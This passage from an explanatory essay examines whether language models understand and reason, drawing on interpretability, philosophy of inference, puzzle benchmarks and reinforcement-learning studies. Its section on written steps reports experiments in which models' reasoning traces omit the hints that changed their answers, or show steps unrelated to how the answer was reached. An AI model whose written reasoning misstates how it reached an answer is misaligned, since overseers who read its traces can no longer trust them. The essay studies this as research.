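cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score for each of several frequencies k:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

The right answer gets the highest score, 1. With a single frequency, though, some wrong answers score almost as well. The table shows the scores for 55 + 71, using 1 and 30 as example frequencies.

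| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 62 | −0.91 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The network added up five frequencies, so that only the right answer scored well on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by disabling the parts that carried out the method and, separately, everything else. They found that the method had formed gradually, before accuracy on new sums jumped, and that the jump came as the network discarded what it had memorised.

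This is clear evidence that training can replace a list of cases with a general procedure. It is less clear whether the procedure amounts to understanding. A pocket calculator also follows a general procedure, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that engineers gave the calculator its method, while the network learned its own in training and compressed thousands of separate facts into it. But someone who understood the principle could apply it to a clock with 12 hours, and this network would need more training.

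They acknowledge this limit by distinguishing crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle for a new problem. Their evidence that models lack the fluid kind comes mainly from ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles whose rules the solver must infer. That evidence is now dated, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this model scored 97.5 percent on the first version. But if understanding depends on internal organisation, the score can't settle the matter until someone finds out how the model solved the puzzles.

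### Good and bad mechanisms side by side

Unlike the small network, large models keep their simpler methods. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, including football. Another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. The correct answer comes from their combined effect. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

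Some of these mechanisms can be separated. One group of researchers looked for weights that matter a little to many inputs and weights that matter only to a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and made the model worse at answering questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied text. So the same model contained both reusable methods and something closer to a store of particular cases.

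A correct mechanism may also fail to determine the model's answer. Other researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of simple arguments, but mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that calls apples institutions than one that calls them fruits.

People also rely on shortcuts, as Beckmann and Queloz accept. They think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. This seems right about people at their best, though many of us rarely do it. For models, this means that finding a good circuit shows that a model can understand something, but not that the circuit produced the answer a user is reading.

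### Causal knowledge that transfers

In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the debate about understanding in language models. They described human understanding as based on concepts that include causal knowledge, which people use to explain events, make predictions and deal with new situations. They allowed that models might have another kind of understanding, based on statistical patterns on a scale no person could manage.

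Good answers may not reflect causal knowledge. For example, BERT scored 77 percent on a test of identifying the unstated assumption behind an argument, only three points below untrained people. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT's score fell to chance.

Exams depend on the assumption that clues like this are not how people pass. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the assumption precise. Let an interpretation of a concept be any function f that gives each text a 1 or a 0, where 1 means that the text counts as a correct use of the concept under that interpretation. The one correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a smallest set S of texts such that, for every interpretation a person might have,

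if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

Keystones, the small sets of questions used to test whether a person understands a concept, work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write faulty haiku. So if someone gives the right definition, we can trust them to write haiku correctly. A model might have misunderstandings that no person has, and then it could pass the same test without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

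"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but they often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. When they judged whether something was an example of a concept, they were wrong about 27.5 percent of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The paper doubles this figure and reports 0.55, so that 1 means chance.) They failed 40 percent of the time when they had to produce an example under certain constraints, and equally often when they had to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

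This is a serious problem for anyone who infers understanding from a good definition. It fits the picture of a committee, since one mechanism may retrieve a definition while others produce the words of a poem. The comparison with people is weaker, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a group of people. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but many teachers have met students who can recite a definition but not apply it.

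Their definition also makes no allowance for careless mistakes, since any wrong answer makes f differ from f*. The same problem affects their response to the objection that defining a concept once is too easy a test. They also required models to classify some examples correctly, and counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The extra requirements helped only modestly. But a model that was right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time. Some of the questions also called for judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias.

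In another experiment, they asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later asked the same models to classify it. On a scale of disagreement where 1 is chance, o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. They also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them, and grade the answers. Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. The average across models was 0.62 on the same scale, so about 31 percent of the grades were wrong.

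Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were by far the most inconsistent models in the first automated test, had two of the three lowest rates in the second. If both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, their results should have been more alike.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The results for the study's reasoning models show no simple trend. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error rate when classifying examples but tied for the highest when editing them. o3-mini was the most consistent about its own examples but scored slightly worse than average when it graded its own answers.

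The experiments also test only part of what Mitchell and Krakauer meant by understanding. They test whether a model can apply a concept's definition to a case, but they don't test knowledge of cause and effect, because a rhyme scheme involves none. A model could get all the poems right without knowing what would happen to a hollandaise if the cook added the butter cold.

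## Whether language models reason

Someone who has never put cold butter in a hollandaise might still use what she knows about butter and egg yolks to work out what would happen. Using existing thoughts to reach a new one in this way is reasoning, and philosophers call each step an inference. They disagree about what distinguishes an inference from one thought merely following another, so the same behaviour can count as reasoning under one definition but not another.

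### Three definitions and a sparrow

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) gives this example: all sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies. Suppose a system reads the two premises and writes the conclusion.

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the strictest definition. In one example, Boghossian wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. He does this quickly, but consciously and voluntarily. According to his Taking Condition, anyone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. To infer that Abe flies, then, a system must believe both premises, appreciate that they support the conclusion, and believe the conclusion for that reason.

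Critics dispute the taking condition even for human thinkers. If taking is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, then the thinker seems to need another inference to get from this belief to the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian denies that taking has to be a thought about one's own thoughts, but then he has to explain what else it could be. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

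On a less demanding definition, reasoning only has to follow the right kind of rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, imagine a reader so absorbed in Descartes that she doesn't consciously notice her front door open and shut. A moment later she finds herself believing her roommate is home. Her landlord opens that door more often than her roommate does, so association alone would have suggested the landlord, but she knows he is abroad. She seems to have inferred who it was without being aware of it.

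On their account, a step is an inference if it follows a logical rule that is built into the system and depends on the structure of the thoughts, not their subject. In Abe's example, the rule is that if all F are G, and a is F, then a is G. A system that follows this rule will also conclude from "all wugs blick" and "Abe is a wug" that Abe blicks. Shea draws a broader distinction. A content-specific step works only because of what its particular input and output are about, as when a network has learned to label certain images "train". A step that is not content-specific applies the same procedure whatever the content, and that procedure need not be a rule of logic. It could calculate how similar any two memories are.

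Changing a premise can help us tell whether a system is using a rule or an association. Given "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", a system might write "Abe flies" only because "sparrow" and "flies" often occur together. That system will probably still write "Abe flies" if the first premise is changed to "No sparrows fly".

The loosest of the three definitions comes from Cameron Buckner, who wants to include animals. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) recounts his example of lions that normally avoid giraffes, whose kick can kill. One population has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness who sees one there judges the situation to be like earlier ones and attacks. Buckner counts this as inference, though she applies no logical rule. According to a survey by Millière and Buckner, a language model that reasons in this sense would have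 to do more than reproduce memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, and general procedures that are sensitive to structure would have to guide its internal states.

A system could meet this definition by comparing Abe with other sparrows, as long as it did so flexibly. For example, if it were told that Abe had a broken wing, it should no longer conclude that he flies. A system that only applied the logical rule would still conclude that he flies, because the premises still imply it.

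### Thinking only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They first answer Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argued in 2024 that ChatGPT doesn't think. Stoljar and Zhang held that a thinker must get most of its inferences right, and that a model would get them wrong because it would draw conclusions about the world from premises about patterns of words. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a model can make inferences even if they are bad ones. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong still accepts that the pupil made one.

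Their own proposal tests a step by how someone can change it, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also do. If you found out that bananas are really red and that you had been the victim of a lifelong prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. Associations don't respond to reasons in this way. If a fish dish once made you sick, its smell may still make you feel ill after you learn that someone had poisoned it. Only certain kinds of experience weaken the association, such as meeting the smell many times without getting sick (extinction) or coming to connect it with something pleasant (counterconditioning).

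Gottlieb and colleagues consider four ways of changing what a model does:

- **More training on text.** A model that had seen only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would continue "sleep" with "furiously". After training on an encyclopedia, it would stop. They call this extinction.
- **Training on human ratings.** Low scores discourage a model from telling users that their questions are stupid. They call this counterconditioning.
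- **Changing the temperature.** This makes all the model's output more or less random, so it doesn't act directly on any particular step.
- **Conversation.** A user can tell the model that Baltimore isn't in Texas, and the model may then correct itself.

Some argue that talking to a language model doesn't give reasons to a thinker, though it looks as if it does. They assume that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which don't change during a conversation. If so, the model can't come to believe what the user tells it, and so can't act for that reason, because nobody can act for a reason they don't believe.

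This is the weakest part of the argument. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories, yet they can follow an argument for a few minutes and change their minds because of it. A model might likewise hold a premise in its internal activity for the length of a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves grant that models appear to learn within a prompt, and that this doesn't look much like association. For example, a model that reads that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9.

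Their reading of training is also open to doubt. Adjusting weights can weaken an association, but it can also produce a general rule, as it did in the small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock. We can therefore infer little about whether a step follows a rule from how training changes it.

### Familiar problems with small changes

A system that applies a rule regardless of content should still solve a problem when its content changes. Researchers have tested this by slightly altering problems that models can solve. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If asked to compare one kilogram of metal with two kilograms of feathers, a model that has learned the usual reply may answer that they weigh the same.

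In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Remarks like this reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent. The accuracy of o1-preview, one of the first models to produce a long reasoning trace, fell by 17.5 percentage points.

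These models seem to have learned, as children do, that a number in a word problem is usually meant to be used. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told young pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave the result as his age. This mistake is a sign of relying on the usual form of a problem, but it doesn't show an inability to reason.

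Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 that models also did worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but only 13 percent of the time when it was improbable, even though the decoding rule was the same. A year later they tested o1, which had been trained on checked answers. It did much better on rare versions of tasks, but was still more accurate when the answer was probable.

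Results like these count against the view that the models reliably applied content-independent rules, but they don't show that the models had no such rules. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a rule can be built into a mind that seldom acts on it because other processes interfere. A system can also act in line with a rule that it doesn't have. If so, a model's right and wrong answers can't settle whether it meets their definition, though they can make one explanation much more plausible than another.

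### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least

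2ⁿ − 1

moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 discs take 1,023.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, while reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on hard ones. The reasoning models also wrote shorter traces as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, though they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in that puzzle, but no more than about five in a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of long river crossings in training.

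Alex Lawsen soon replied with a short paper that credited an AI model as an author. He pointed out that the river puzzles have no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people, but the scoring program still marked the models as failing. He also argued that the largest towers need more moves than the models were allowed to write out. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 discs.

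His point about the river is decisive for those puzzles. The one about length explains less, since the models failed at around ten discs, and 1,023 moves would have fitted within their limit. But a long list of moves also punishes small slips severely. If a solver gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake is

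0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

A person writing out a thousand Tower of Hanoi moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, and nobody would conclude that she couldn't reason. The programs the models wrote are only slightly better evidence that the models had the general procedure, because textbooks have printed such programs for decades.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025. When they used only river puzzles that have a solution, the models easily solved versions with more than a hundred pairs, so unsolvable puzzles explained the earlier failure on the river crossing. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still began to fail at about eight discs, even when they could give the moves in stages. Limited output length therefore did not fully explain that failure.

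Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a system built from small language models to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system prompted the models several times for each move and chose the answer by vote. The experimenters had supplied the strategy, so the system didn't discover how to solve the puzzle. The result does show that a system can follow a rule for a million steps when each step is simple and something corrects the mistakes. Under the rule-based definition, whether the *model* is reasoning depends on whether the voting program is part of the reasoner.

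### Content and form

People are also sensitive to content when they reason. Many accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, as we can see by replacing "roses" with "dogs".

Another example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule has been broken. The answer is A and 7, since an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the A but overlook the 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, where the correct answer is to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

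Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave language models reasoning tasks in which logic sometimes conflicted with common knowledge. Like people, the models were more accurate when the two agreed, and they made similar errors when the two conflicted. They were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. If these content effects alone proved that models don't reason, they would also prove that people don't. But the shared errors don't show that models reason as people do, because any system that combines logic with knowledge of the subject might make them.

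Researchers can look inside the network to check whether a model has a rule that it sometimes fails to apply. One circuit processes the logical form of syllogisms, and mechanisms that respond to content can override it, as one would expect if the model had a rule and other processes interfered with it. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, this means the errors are failures to apply a rule that the model has.

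A network trained on short programs provides a clearer case. In 2025 Y. Wu and colleagues gave a transformer programs with lines such as "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b", mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for the value of one variable. At first the network guessed among the numbers. It then learned a shortcut that favoured lines near the start of the program. Finally it learned to follow the chain of assignments back to its source, whatever the letters and numbers were. The researchers edited the network's internal activity and showed that it moved information from line to line as though it were using an addressable memory.

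Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of computation that doesn't depend on content. It meets Shea's definition. They leave open whether it meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, which also requires representations whose parts are arranged like words in a sentence, and a logical rule that would still be built in even if the network made mistakes. The network trained only on these programs, whereas a model trained on ordinary text has many more shortcuts available, and the syllogism circuit shows that they can prevail.

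### What the written steps do

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations one after another before producing the next token. Some problems need more. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and you have to say where each cup ends up. The obvious method is to update the positions after every swap, so a longer shuffle takes more steps. Under a standard assumption in the theory of computation, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track shuffles of every length if it has to answer at once.

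Writing out the intermediate steps removes this limit. After the first swap, the model writes down the new order of the cups. It then reads that order as part of its input, applies the second swap, writes the result, and continues. Each written step gives the network another pass through all its layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers allowed a trace proportional in length to the problem can solve a larger class of problems than transformers that answer immediately. If the trace's length can grow as any fixed power of the problem's length, they can solve exactly the problems that computer scientists regard as efficiently solvable.

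These theorems describe what a model could do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training finds that setting, or that a particular trace records the steps that led to the answer. When a person does a long sum on paper, she works partly from what she wrote at the previous step. Millière and Buckner point out that a model need not use its earlier steps this way.

The strongest evidence that a model's written steps sometimes aren't how it reaches its answer comes from experiments with mazes. In 2025 Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to find routes through mazes, using examples that gave the steps of a standard search algorithm before each solution. The trained models often wrote steps that broke the algorithm's rules and then gave a correct route. The researchers also trained models on examples whose steps came from a different maze. These models did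 about as well as the others, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

So the steps can't always have helped by being valid reasons for the answer. Producing more tokens gives a network more computation, even if the tokens are meaningless. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained transformers to write a row of dots before answering, and the transformers solved certain problems that they couldn't solve by answering straight away. But dots don't record intermediate results, so they wouldn't help with the cups in the way that writing down the order does.

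Traces from large models can also leave out what determined the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. Other experiments show that the written steps can affect the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's trace and had the model continue. The final answer usually changed on some kinds of question and rarely on others.

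How much these findings matter depends on how reasoning is defined. The experiments with hints and mazes give good reason not to accept a trace in which a model writes "since all sparrows fly" as a record of the model taking a premise to support a conclusion, even though it looks like one. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models follow general procedures, because the network could follow a procedure internally while the trace describes something else.

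### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning

Models that write long reasoning traces were trained on checked answers. One view is that this training teaches them to reason. Another is that the base model had already learned everything it needed from human text, and the training only makes it use the right methods more often.

Researchers compare the two by giving each model many attempts at a problem. They count it as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and call the share of problems solved in this way pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

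1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a test, and that after reinforcement learning it always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The training makes the model much better at solving a problem in one attempt, but it also stops the model from using methods that occasionally worked.

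Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but worse with many. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods of reinforcement learning mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. By contrast, training a model on traces written by a stronger model did extend what it could solve.

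That year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model for mathematics with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a set of competition problems rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards went to correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must have gained the ability in earlier training. The method didn't work on models from other families, so the result may be better evidence about Qwen's earlier training than about reinforcement learning in general.

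One objection to Yue and colleagues is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct number by bad reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model on recent competition problems, however many attempts they allowed. The result depends on how well the second model can recognise sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are also a poor explanation of the programming results, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

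Researchers at Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks that included logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a base model trained only to predict text. The experiment is evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but not that it can add them directly to what a model learns from human writing.

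The distinction between adding an ability and drawing one out is also less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would need about 10³⁰ attempts to expect one complete solution. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 99 percent per step, more than a third of attempts will succeed. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it couldn't solve the problem. In such a case, the model learned the steps from human text, and reinforcement learning enabled it to build long arguments from them.

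Under the rule-based definition of reasoning, this could be the difference between having a rule and applying it reliably. Pass@k can't establish which happened, because it counts successes regardless of how the model produced them.

### Mathematics, games and research in 2026

Most of these disputes concern models that developers have since replaced. The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematical problems whose hardest level is called Tier 4. When Epoch introduced that level in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version with 43 problems. The model then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated.

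A model that only recalled solutions to familiar problems would be unlikely to do this. The result is strong evidence of reasoning under Buckner's definition, which requires flexible and general procedures. It's weaker evidence under the rule-based definition, because a correct answer to a hard problem doesn't show whether the model followed logical rules, made inspired guesses and tested them, or did both.

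Proofs are more informative than answers, since each step has to follow from earlier ones. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step by fixed rules that don't depend on what the mathematics is about. Passing this check shows that the argument is valid, which a reader of an ordinary trace can't be sure of. It doesn't show that the model found the argument by following those rules, since it might have produced many candidates and kept the ones that passed. OpenAI warns of possible errors in the manuscripts without Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

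Games that come without instructions are a better test of flexibility. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in interactive environments whose rules and aims it must discover by acting. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored less than 1 percent when the test was released in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the surrounding program that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

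Both scores are far higher than critics of earlier models would have predicted, and either would be hard to explain by memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. The gap between them shows how much performance depends on the surrounding program, as with the voting system that solved the 20-disc tower. On Buckner's definition, the case that the model reasons about these games is stronger with OpenAI's harness than with the standard one, although the weights are the same.

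Research has no fixed set of answers that a program can use to check each attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to measure how often agents fail at research, and both models are older than Astra.

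The study is most relevant to Boghossian's definition, because a researcher has to judge whether her evidence supports her conclusion. But the rejections don't show that the agents made no such judgements. As Gottlieb and colleagues argue against Stoljar and Zhang, someone who takes weak evidence to support a conclusion has still made an inference. Deciding whether the agents made such judgements would require evidence that they have beliefs, which rejected papers and solved problems don't provide.
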